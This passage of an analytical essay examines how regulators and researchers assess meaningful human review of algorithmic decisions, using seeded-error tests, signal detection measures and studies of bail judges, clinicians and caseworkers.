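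The ICO uses the example of a manager whose screen marks candidates red, amber or green. She has been trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the rejections of the red candidates solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. One recruitment round can therefore include both meaningful and meaningless human involvement.

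An examiner who read only the employer's training material would find nothing wrong, so she would also have to look at what the manager opened and for how long. The override rate could mislead her too, because the manager may reject plenty of green candidates and so seem independent of the tool. The manager's checks can catch a poor candidate with a high score but not a good one with a low score, and they leave out the people who have most reason to want a human to consider their application.

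The ICO tells employers either to involve a human meaningfully in the decision about each candidate or to treat the process as automated and apply the safeguards. This rule is sensible if every person is owed consideration, but it isn't necessarily the best way to prevent errors. Suppose the agency's model marks 300 of its 1,000 recommendations as doubtful, including 60 of the 100 wrong ones. If the reviewer ignored the other 700, she could spend half an hour on each doubtful file instead of nine minutes on every file. She might then catch 50 wrong recommendations, five more than reviewer B. But the other 700 claimants would lose their benefits without meaningful human involvement, 40 of them wrongly. An agency that cared only about the total number of errors might prefer this, but under the ICO's rule it would have to treat the process as automated and apply the safeguards.

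### Sorting the regulators' tests

The Dutch and EU regulators have produced longer tests that partly answer Green's complaint that policies give no way to judge whether a particular arrangement is good enough. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its tool for consultation in March 2025, with questions about the reviewer, the technology, the process and the organisation's governance. The regulator warns that the tool is not a checklist, since not every question suits every process. *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) explains that the final version, published in July, covers the same four subjects. The stated purpose is to ensure careful decisions and to prevent algorithms from unintentionally excluding people or discriminating against them.

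In May 2026 the EDPS turned its 2025 briefing into a self-assessment for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The checklist is meant to reveal gaps and doesn't certify legal compliance. The table sorts the main items by aim, using the consultation version of the Dutch tool.

| Test | Error correction | Accountability | Dignity |
|---|---|---|---|
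| ICO draft guidance | Training in the system's logic and limits; review of the relevant data before the decision takes effect | Discretion and authority to alter the decision; a record of the human's involvement | A human considers every case |
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens tool | Deliberately wrong outputs; enough time; screens that don't steer the reviewer; some decisions made without the algorithm | Freedom to overrule without punishment; reasons for accepting or rejecting an output | Room for circumstances the algorithm ignores; contact with the person where necessary |
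| EDPS checklist | Injected anomalies; error detection rate; measured effect on the quality of decisions | Documented roles; decision logs; power to halt the system without reprisal | Accessible appeals; feedback from affected people |

Error correction gets the most attention. The Dutch authority suggests testing reviewers with seeded errors, which it calls "mystery shopping". It also suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not flag, so that reviewers can't assume everyone they review is a suspect. Some of its questions concern how the screen presents a case, since a risk score in red may suggest fraud where there is none, and seeing the label "potential fraudster" first may influence how a reviewer judges everything else. To find out whether reviewers think for themselves, the organisation can ask them to decide several cases before they see the algorithm's output,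 then compare their decisions with it. This shows how often they disagree with the algorithm, but not who is right.

Only the EDPS checklist includes measuring how oversight affects the quality of decisions, which comes close to measuring counterfactual impact. Some of its suggested indicators are more useful than others. The override rate doesn't distinguish reviewer A from reviewer B, but the error detection rate does (20% for A and 45% for B). The Dutch authority treats the number of overrides more cautiously, as a starting point for investigation. The EDPS also says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be used until it is fixed. So if a reviewer catches many errors, that may be evidence that the agency should withdraw the model.

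The tests cover power more thoroughly than answerability. The EDPS illustrates why power matters with the case of Ofqual, the English exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of pupils received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The Dutch tool also covers what happens to reviewers who use their formal powers. The Polish employment advisers, for example, rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment for mistakes, and their handbook warned that the system recorded every change.

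One item in the EDPS checklist could have a similar effect. It recommends a formal escalation procedure for cases where a human disagrees with a system's high-confidence output. That may prevent rash overrides. But if rejecting a recommendation leads to a meeting with senior management and confirming it takes one click, reviewers will have a good reason to confirm.

Logs do little for answerability, because the person named in a log may know nothing about the decision. The Dutch tool is better on this point, because it expects training to enable reviewers to justify both accepting and rejecting an output. It also warns organisations not to leave responsibility with the reviewer alone, because she may then be blamed for a badly designed system. An examiner still has to establish who else is answerable. Missing records are also a problem. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, acknowledged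 a concern that people selected by its software did not always get meaningful human intervention, or that it had not yet been able to show that they did.

Laws and regulators address dignity less than any other aim. The Dutch authority takes it most seriously and asks which human qualities an algorithm lacks when a decision has to respect human dignity. Two similar examples show how it goes further than the ICO. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. In the Dutch example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker who clocked in late, and the reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment that day. A manager who looked only at the clocking-in data could pass the ICO's test without learning of such an appointment.

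Claimants don't always welcome more attention, though. The Dutch authority points out that a request for more information can be a burden and may feel like an investigation. The EDPS recommends hiding sensitive data that a reviewer doesn't strictly need, which protects claimants' privacy but may also hide the illness that explains why someone missed a deadline. Neither regulator's test includes asking claimants whether they thought anyone had considered what they said.

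The rights to express a view and to contest the decision, in Article 22(3) of the GDPR and in its British successor, apply only to solely automated decisions. If an agency adds a reviewer whose involvement is meaningful, the decision is no longer solely automated and the claimant loses those rights. Other laws may still guarantee a hearing. If they don't, a claimant whose file a reviewer read carefully could have less opportunity to speak than one whose benefit the software stopped by itself.

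## Error correction: testing whether reviewers can recognise a wrong recommendation

Regulators ask for competent reviewers, by which they mostly mean trained and qualified ones. An examiner must compare a reviewer's decisions with the right answers to find out whether she can recognise wrong recommendations. Psychologists can measure this ability in people who search for something that is usually absent, and the same measures work in a benefits office.

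### Competence as a detection task

Stafford's *Good bias* traces signal detection theory to wartime studies of radar operators, who had to decide whether a blip on a noisy screen was an aircraft. An operator could err by missing a real aircraft or by reporting one that wasn't there. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI systems, who have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs instead of aircraft.

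At the fictional benefits agency, the *hit rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of right ones that she rejects. Reviewer A's hit rate is 20% and her false alarm rate is 3.3% (30 of the 900 right recommendations). Reviewer B's rates are 45% and 0.6%.

A hit rate means little by itself, because a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%. The theory therefore separates *sensitivity*, which is how well she can tell wrong recommendations from right ones, from her *response criterion*, which is how suspicious she has to be before she rejects one. Imagine that every file leaves her with some degree of suspicion. For right recommendations it varies around a low average, and for wrong ones around a higher average, in two bell curves of the same width. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance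 between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the point at which she starts to reject, measured from halfway between the averages:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 20% becomes about −0.84. For A, d′ is −0.84 − (−1.83), or about 1.0. For B it is −0.13 − (−2.54), or about 2.4. A reviewer who guessed would score 0.

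Their criteria are almost identical, at about 1.3, so A and B are about equally reluctant to reject a recommendation, but B is better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. If A's manager told her to be more suspicious, she could catch 45 errors a month, as B does, but at her present sensitivity she would also reject about 119 right recommendations, compared with B's 5. More time, better training or a clearer screen might raise her sensitivity instead.

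A criterion is a kind of bias, but Stafford argues that this kind of bias shouldn't be removed. Every reviewer needs a criterion, and the best one depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If wrongly rejecting a recommendation means paying somebody for an extra month, while missing an error leaves a family without rent money, the agency may reasonably accept more false alarms to miss fewer errors.

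A low d′ doesn't prove the reviewer is at fault, either. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for cues, which even an attentive person can miss if the interface is badly designed or there is too little time. The measure therefore reflects the reviewer's working conditions, such as having nine minutes a file, as well as the reviewer's ability. It also depends on the assumption about the two bell curves, so an examiner should always report the hit rate and false alarm rate alongside it.

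### Why the override rate can't measure competence

Suppose reviewer C never opens a file and rejects every twentieth recommendation. On average, she will reject 5 wrong recommendations and 45 right ones.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations rejected (of 100) | Right recommendations rejected (of 900) | Override rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 5% | 1.0 |
| B | 45 | 5 | 5% | 2.4 |
| C | 5 | 45 | 5% | 0 |

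The override rate counts rejections whether or not they were correct, so it is the same for all the reviewers. Setting a target for rejections would not help. If the agency required 100 a month, A would catch about 33 wrong recommendations instead of 20, but she would also reject about 67 right ones instead of 30. C could meet the target by rejecting every tenth file.

The override rate also depends on how often the model is wrong. A perfect reviewer would reject 10% of the agency's recommendations today, but only 2% if the engineers reduced the number of wrong ones from 100 to 20. A falling override rate may therefore mean that the reviewer has stopped reading or that the model has improved.

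The rejection rate does set an upper limit on how many wrong recommendations a reviewer can have caught. If 100 recommendations are wrong and she rejects 50 in total, she can't have caught more than half of the wrong ones. If she rejects none, her hit rate is zero, however qualified she is.

### Running a seeded-error test

To calculate a hit rate, the examiner must know which recommendations are wrong. She could ask the auditor to recheck a random sample of finished files, but 100 files would contain only about ten wrong recommendations. Seeding errors gives her more of them in less time.

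The seeded errors should resemble the mistakes the model makes in practice. The auditor found that four in ten wrong recommendations came from misreading back wages, so 20 of 50 seeded errors should be of that type, and the rest should reflect the other causes she found. If the examiner plants only absurd errors, such as a claimant aged 140, the hit rate will be too high. It may be somewhat too high anyway, because the examiner cannot plant types of error that no one has discovered yet.

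The file must also contain something that could expose the mistake. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, argue that people who use a system's output often have no independent way to verify it. They recommend supplying "defeaters", information that the system is unreliable in a specific case. For a back-wages error, the defeater could be a payslip marked "arrears". If the agency doesn't put payslips in the file, even B will miss the error, and the remedy is to add them. For this reason, the examiner should report hit rates separately for each type of error.

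Seeded errors don't measure false alarms, which are correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects. To measure those, the auditor can recheck the 50 real recommendations that the reviewer rejected in a month. If 30 were correct, out of roughly 900 correct recommendations in total, the false alarm rate is about 3%. The rate would barely change if the true total were 880 or 920.

To keep reviewers from spotting the test, the seeded files should arrive through the normal queue, with ordinary reference numbers and the usual untidy attachments, and not all on the same morning. Someone outside the reviewer's team should keep the list of seeded files, because a manager whose own performance depends on the result has a reason to drop hints. Reviewers talk to each other, so the examiner shouldn't use the same file twice in one office.

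The greatest danger is to real claimants, who could lose their income if the examiner attached a false recommendation to a live case and the reviewer confirmed it. It is safer to use copies of closed files with the identities changed, and to block any decision on them before it reaches the payment system. The contact details in the copies should lead to the test team, since a conscientious reviewer may ring the claimant. The auditor should not leave a real error in the queue to see whether anyone finds it. Fifty extra files at nine minutes each take seven and a half hours, and unless the agency relieves the reviewer of other work, the reviewer will have that much less time for real cases.

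The examiner then has to decide how many errors to plant. If a reviewer catches 10 of 50, her measured hit rate is 20%, but the 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 11% to 33%. If she catches 2 of 10, the interval runs from 6% to 51%, so she could be as bad as A or as good as B. If she catches 40 of 200, it narrows to between 15% and 26%. Fifty errors are usually enough to tell A from B, but not to tell a reviewer who catches 20% from one who catches 30%. An office with ten reviewers could give each of them five seeded errors, which would give a reasonably good estimate of the office's hit rate but reveal very little about each reviewer's.

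The examiner should also set the pass mark before she sees the results. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete standards, an organisation can later justify almost any oversight arrangement as the best possible one.

### Rare errors and announced tests

People find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, and this is partly rational. Suppose the agency's model improves until only 10 of its 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The odds that a given recommendation is wrong fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 99, so a sensible reviewer would want evidence eleven times as strong before rejecting it. If B shifted her criterion by exactly that much and kept her d′ of 2.4, her hit rate would fall from 45% to about 13%. She would catch one or two of the ten remaining errors, even though she was as able and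 attentive as before.

Real reviewers probably won't be as attentive as before, and field evidence shows how tedious checking can become. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. They disliked the repetition and couldn't see whether their corrections changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, but they still doubted their impact. The study didn't measure how many errors the tutors missed, so it shows a likely cause of inattention but not whether inattention led to missed errors.

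Seeded errors can distort the test when the model rarely makes real ones. If an examiner put 50 seeded errors into one month's files from the improved model, the share of wrong recommendations would rise from 1% to nearly 6%. A reviewer who kept finding mistakes would become more suspicious, and the test would overstate how many she normally catches. With the agency's present model, the examiner could seed ten errors a month for five months and raise the share only from 10% to about 11%. The more reliable the model, the more slowly the examiner has to add errors, so the same test of the improved model would take much longer.

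Announcing a test has a similar effect. In experiments with non-experts on a simulated medical task, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning reduced how much participants adopted the AI's bias. A reviewer who knows that the test is on Tuesday has had such a warning, and she may read that day's files more carefully than Wednesday's. But complete secrecy could seem like entrapment and may damage trust. The agency can tell its reviewers that it plants errors throughout the year without telling them when or in which files. If knowing this keeps them alert, that is a benefit, but the measured hit rate then applies only as long as the agency keeps planting errors.

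### What recent experiments found

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gave 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students an AI system that gradually failed. Participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but in the experiment it was right about 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

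Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so 58% is also their hit rate for that block. There is no matching false alarm rate, because the block contained no correct recommendations to reject. Only six of the 48 participants said without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly.

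Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, but this did not protect their independence. Although their unaided accuracy stayed roughly constant, their final answers in the last block were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Some of those who classified first must have abandoned a correct diagnosis. The experiment was small and artificial. The system's accuracy fell in steps to zero within 40 recordings, and participants had no patient to examine. In a clinic they would have more information but less time, and the malfunction might be much subtler.

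In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran something close to a seeded-error test with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one of two versions of a piece of student work, with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other, which teachers could easily work out because the work listed which of its five answers were correct. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed mark to a colleague or to an AI system.

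When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks about 1.4 points from the fair one, and those who thought it came from an AI gave marks about 1.6 points from it. In the paper's regression, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference. Harsh errors matter at the benefits agency, where every wrong recommendation would take money from someone entitled to it. But teachers were still 1.4 points off when they thought a colleague had proposed the mark, so much of the failure had nothing to do with AI. Each teacher judged a single hypothetical case, so the results can't establish any individual's competence.

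The work attributed to AI in this experiment did not come from a real AI system. Goulas and colleagues checked that their planted mistakes resembled those ChatGPT-4o made in grading, but more recent language models may make fewer mistakes and produce more fluent justifications for them. A persuasive justification could itself mislead reviewers. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. Wrong recommendations with simple, easily understood explanations made their choices significantly less accurate.

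Discrimination is harder to detect than a wrong mark because each decision can look reasonable on its own. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four had equal qualifications, and names or affiliations signalled their race. Without AI advice, people chose candidates from different groups at equal rates, according to *BiasLab* (2026), but with a racially biased recommender they picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

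*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports a much lower figure for professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train a "generic" AI, which took account of gender and nationality, and a "fair" one, which did not. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. In 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals were shown 12 pairs of these participants as applicants and chose one from each pair, either with help from one of the AIs or without AI. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

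Participants picked the applicant with the better AI grade only about 55% of the time, even when the difference in grades was large, and they followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women, although they had been warned in the instructions that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

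Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the frequent rejections as algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. But the discriminatory advice still shifted outcomes towards what it recommended. This is probably the best practical argument against relying on override rates. An organisation whose staff overrode the AI in almost half of all cases might think its oversight was vigorous, even though the AI's bias towards men was still influencing decisions.

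The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. That conclusion is reasonable, but participants earned money for choosing applicants who performed well, and most would have earned more by following either AI than by relying on their own judgment. The generic model also predicted performance somewhat more accurately than the fair one. Participants who followed the generic model may have noticed the discrimination and chosen not to give up earnings to correct it, so the experiment can't separate competence from motivation.

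### An accidental test in child welfare

An older study is more favourable to reviewers. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool that scored reports of child neglect or maltreatment from 1 to 20, to help hotline workers decide which to investigate. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool marked the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the tool wrong data, so some of the scores workers saw differed from those the model would have produced with correct data.

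De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports. Workers sent 66% of all flagged reports for investigation, compared with 57% of those that the tool had flagged by mistake. This difference is real but modest.

Workers did better with scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated reports with understated scores led to support for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated reports. The workers had evidently found signs of risk that the screen did not show.

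The fault served as a seeded-error test in which the errors were real, the workers didn't know about them, and children's safety depended on the decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a randomised trial of this kind would be unethical, and that people may behave differently when the calls are hypothetical. A weakness is that "wrong" here means different from the model's intended score. A worker might have had a good reason to close a correctly flagged report, such as a recent investigation of the same family, so the 34% can't be used as a false alarm rate.

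Two things may explain why these workers caught errors that the physicians missed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers could still open the county's records, where the data were correct, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed. The physicians had only a heart sound and the AI's assessment of it. The comparison is loose, but it supports giving reviewers evidence that doesn't come through the model. It is also a reason to worry about the next generation of hotline workers, who will have learned the job while seeing the tool's scores.

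The study also shows that seeded errors are more limited when a decision rests on a prediction. The benefits agency can establish whether someone is entitled to a payment now, but nobody can know yet whether a child will come to harm next year. When the outcome is still unknown, an examiner can plant faulty data or a miscalculated score, like those the Allegheny fault produced, but not a prediction she knows to be false. To test for discrimination, she could plant pairs of files that differ only in the claimant's nationality and see whether the reviewer treats them alike. That tests only one idea of fairness, and Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that there are several and that no system can satisfy them all at once.

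### Credentials, training records and interviews

Most organisations will prefer checking paperwork to testing people. Langer, Lazar and Baum imagine a checklist with items such as whether the overseer is adequately trained and knows that people tend to trust AI too much. An auditor can complete it in an afternoon, before the system goes live and without planting wrong recommendations. Testing people requires expertise in running studies, and someone has to decide whether to repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. As a compromise, Langer and colleagues suggest testing people when the checklist gives no clear answer.

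The evidence suggests that credentials are a poor guide to who will catch errors. Experience made no difference among Schlicker and colleagues' participants. The EDPS reports a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and wrong suggestions significantly reduced their accuracy whatever their experience. Among the Greek teachers, those who were younger, highly educated and confident with technology deferred most to the AI, though they might well look like ideal candidates on paper. The Allegheny workers' earlier training may have helped them, but the study couldn't test this. Credentials are more useful for ruling people out, since somebody who doesn't know the benefit rules can't recognise a wrongful cancellation.

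A training record shows only that a reviewer attended. Explaining the algorithm may not be enough either. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. Some professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right, and without that feedback reviewers may learn very little from years in the job. A better course would have reviewers judge old files with known answers and then see their scores, which would also give the examiner the measurement they want.

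Interviews are good for finding out why a reviewer misses errors. She may explain that payslips open in a separate program that takes two minutes to load, which testers couldn't learn from her hit rate. But interviews are poor evidence of competence, because people can't report errors they didn't notice. Most of Schlicker and colleagues' participants would have told an interviewer that the AI was working as before. The hiring and banking professionals thought their strength was judging each applicant's particular situation, but in the experiment they overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences about gender and nationality.

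Walter (2023) argued that organisations should use human monitors only where they have proved effective at preventing harm in the case at hand. That standard may be impossible to meet for some decisions because nobody can say what the right answer was. The benefits agency does not have that excuse, because it has closed files and an auditor who knows how the model fails. It could test a reviewer on 50 of those files before she confirms her first real cancellation.

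## Error correction: testing whether review improves decisions

A reviewer can catch every seeded error in a test and still make no difference to who loses their benefits. The test measures whether she can recognise errors. Her counterfactual impact, the difference between outcomes with and without her review, also depends on what happens after she rejects a decision.

Suppose reviewer B rejects her usual 45 wrong recommendations, and a manager with a savings target reinstates all of them. As many claimants wrongly lose their money as if she had not reviewed the files. The same happens if payments stop on Friday and the files reach the reviewer on Monday, unless someone then restores the money. An examiner can find reinstated and late rejections by following a sample of rejections through to the payment records. Duplication is harder to spot, because each check looks useful on its own. If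 a later payroll check would have caught the same 45 errors before any payment stopped, B has only saved the payroll team some time.

A reviewer whose rejections all take effect can also make things worse, and reviewer A may be doing so.

### Counting and weighing the errors

Without a reviewer, 100 people wrongly lose their benefits because of the model's errors. Reviewer A prevents 20 of these errors, but she also rejects 30 correct recommendations, so 30 people who are no longer entitled to benefits keep receiving them. The agency now makes 80 wrongful stops and 30 wrongful payments, a total of 110 errors. With reviewer B, it makes 60 errors. With reviewer C, who rejects every twentieth file without opening it, it makes 140.

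| Arrangement | Wrongful stops | Wrongful payments | Total errors | Better than no review if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 100 | – |
| Reviewer A | 80 | 30 | 110 | 1.5 |
| Reviewer B | 55 | 5 | 60 | 0.11 |
| Reviewer C | 95 | 45 | 140 | 9 |

The total treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which few people would accept. Let w be the number of wrongful payments that are as bad as one wrongful stop. The harm is 100w without review and 80w + 30 with A. A helps only if 20w is greater than 30, which means w must be above 1.5, or somewhat higher if her salary is counted.

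C doesn't read, so when w is above 9 she helps only because she moves the agency a little way towards ignoring the model and paying all 1,000 claimants. Paying them all would be better still, because 900 wrongful payments would do less harm than 100 wrongful stops.

Choosing w is a moral decision. Researchers can measure how many people fall behind on rent after a wrongful stop, or how often the agency reclaims an overpayment and leaves the claimant in debt, but they can't measure how much a missed rent payment matters compared with a sum of public money. People who answer to the public should decide that before they see the results. An examiner can help by reporting the threshold. A statement such as "A is worth having if a wrongful stop is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment" is useful to readers who disagree about w.

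### Ways to estimate the impact

The agency could randomly send half of its files to the reviewer and act on the other half without review. Any difference in errors, beyond what chance would produce, would then be due to the review. This design also detects effects nobody thought to look for, such as payment clerks checking a file less carefully because a reviewer has approved it. But Article 22 of the GDPR may forbid decisions that no human has checked. The agency would also need almost 30,000 files to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an error rate of 11% with A and 10% without her. That is nearly two and a half years' work, and an expert would have to establish the right answer in every file.

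Comparing reviewers with each other is easier than testing whether review improves decisions. If a rota gives two reviewers similar files, differences in their results come from the reviewers. This shows which reviewer is better, but to tell whether either is better than having no reviewer, the examiner must also work out what the software would have done alone.

An expert can also re-examine a sample of finished files. This is the most efficient method at the agency, because every recommendation is known to take effect without review. Files that the reviewer confirmed end the same way with or without her, so the expert needs to check only the ones she rejected. If 20 of A's 50 rejections in a month were right and 30 were wrong, she prevented 20 wrongful stops and added 30 wrongful payments. At that error rate, checking about 200 rejections, or four months' worth, would give an 80% chance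 of showing that she is wrong more often than right.

The expert should not see the model's recommendation or the reviewer's decision, since they could sway her too. She may also need evidence from outside the file, because the file may lack documents the reviewer never saw, such as a payslip. Re-examination also misses any effects of review elsewhere in the office, which the randomised design might reveal.

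### The outcome nobody sees

Re-examination works at the agency because an expert can establish whether somebody was entitled to a payment, whatever the agency decided. Many other decisions depend on predictions, and the decision determines which predictions anyone can check. For example, a court can find out whether a defendant would come back for his trial only if the judge releases him. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*.

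An agency can create a similar problem by measuring errors through appeals. Suppose 30% of people who wrongly lose their benefit appeal, and all of them win. The agency would see 30 successful appeals a month without review and 24 with A's review, and might conclude that she had improved decisions. Appeals would not reveal her 30 wrongful payments, because nobody appeals against receiving money, so a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would score best on this measure.

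### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, worked around the problem in a study of bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. Judges there had to release most defendants before trial while keeping misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low. An algorithm recommended release or detention. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges overrode it in 18% of 37,855 cases. They overrode about 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain.

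A judge may override the algorithm because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, or because she disagrees about who is risky. To separate these reasons, Angelova and her colleagues compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate that would have resulted if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest risk scores.

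The benefits agency could do the same. A continues payments to 50 claimants a month, so a fair comparison is a rule that continues payments to the 50 claimants for whom the model's confidence is lowest. If 25 of the recommendations the rule overrode were wrong, compared with 20 of those A overrode, the rule would do better for any value of w, because it would continue the same number of payments and more of them would be correct.

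The researchers could estimate the missing outcomes because the court's rota assigned cases to judges more or less at random within a given shift, and some judges released many more people than others. They used results from the most lenient judges to approximate what would happen if everyone with a given score went free, and extrapolated to cover the remaining gap. When they instead assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, they could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

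With the extrapolation, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same shares in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random, as reviewer C does.

The good judges would have been hard to identify in advance. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for serious violence while on release, detaining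 more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

These figures depend on the extrapolation, although other methods gave similar results. They also depend on the assumption that a judge's only job is to prevent misconduct. That is reasonable for bail in this city, where judges were legally required to consider nothing else, but less so for sentencing. New arrests also depend partly on where the police were looking, so an algorithm can predict arrests well without predicting crime equally well.

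Angelova and colleagues also cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that hiring managers with high override rates made worse hires. But following the algorithm more closely isn't necessarily an improvement. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, yet misconduct hardly changed.

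### Two randomised trials of a risk score

Researchers have also run trials in American courts that randomised whether the judge saw a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA predicts missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes, and comes with a recommendation. A judge decided every case, so the trials directly test whether the software helps humans decide. Working out how the software would do without a judge takes more inference.

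*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge either released the person without a deposit or required cash bail. The selective labels problem arises because nobody knows how many of the people required to post cash bail would have behaved well without it.

Randomisation partly solves this problem. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group. Without the PSA, the judge releases 700 people, of whom 560 behave well and 140 don't. With it, she releases 650, of whom 530 behave well and 120 don't. Because the groups were assigned at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. That number is unknown, but 30 fewer of them went free in the second group, so the judge must have imposed bail needlessly on 30 more people. She also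 made 20 fewer mistaken releases. Seeing the PSA therefore added a net ten errors, although the total in each group remains unknown.

In the real data, judges who saw the PSA agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but they didn't become significantly more accurate. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found a larger effect in a natural experiment, where lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges may expect more blame for a release that goes wrong if the software had advised against it.

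Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range of possible results for the PSA on its own. Even so, the PSA alone would clearly have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge, especially on non-white arrestees. For missed court dates, they preferred the judge when they weighted a needless bail at least 1.63 times as heavily as a mistaken release. At lower weights the result was unclear, and they did not prefer the PSA at any weight they tried. They got a similar result when they asked Llama 3, a now outdated language model, to make the decisions.

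This seems to contradict the study of bail judges, in which the algorithm outperformed nine judges out of ten. Differences between the courts and algorithms may explain some of the discrepancy, but the two comparisons also measure different things. The Dane County comparison used the PSA's recommendations unchanged, and these were harsher than the judge's decisions. About 37% of them were for cash bail, which she imposed in about 25% of cases when deciding alone. An algorithm can rank defendants well and still lead to a lot of needless bail if its threshold is too low. Comparing the algorithm with judges at the same release rate removes that effect. An agency whose reviewer outperforms the software should therefore check whether changing the threshold would produce the same improvement.

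The newer trial shows how much the answer can depend on values. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from four counties in Utah, where judges were harsher than the PSA. They imposed cash bail against a PSA recommendation for release in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the PSA, and in 46.1% when they did. Whether this made their decisions better depended on how much weight the researchers gave to cash bail itself, to a crime after each kind of decision, and to regret over an outcome that the other decision would have avoided. The more weight they gave to cash bail, the more often the judges with the PSA made better decisions than those without it. Under some combinations of weights, neither group's decisions were clearly better.

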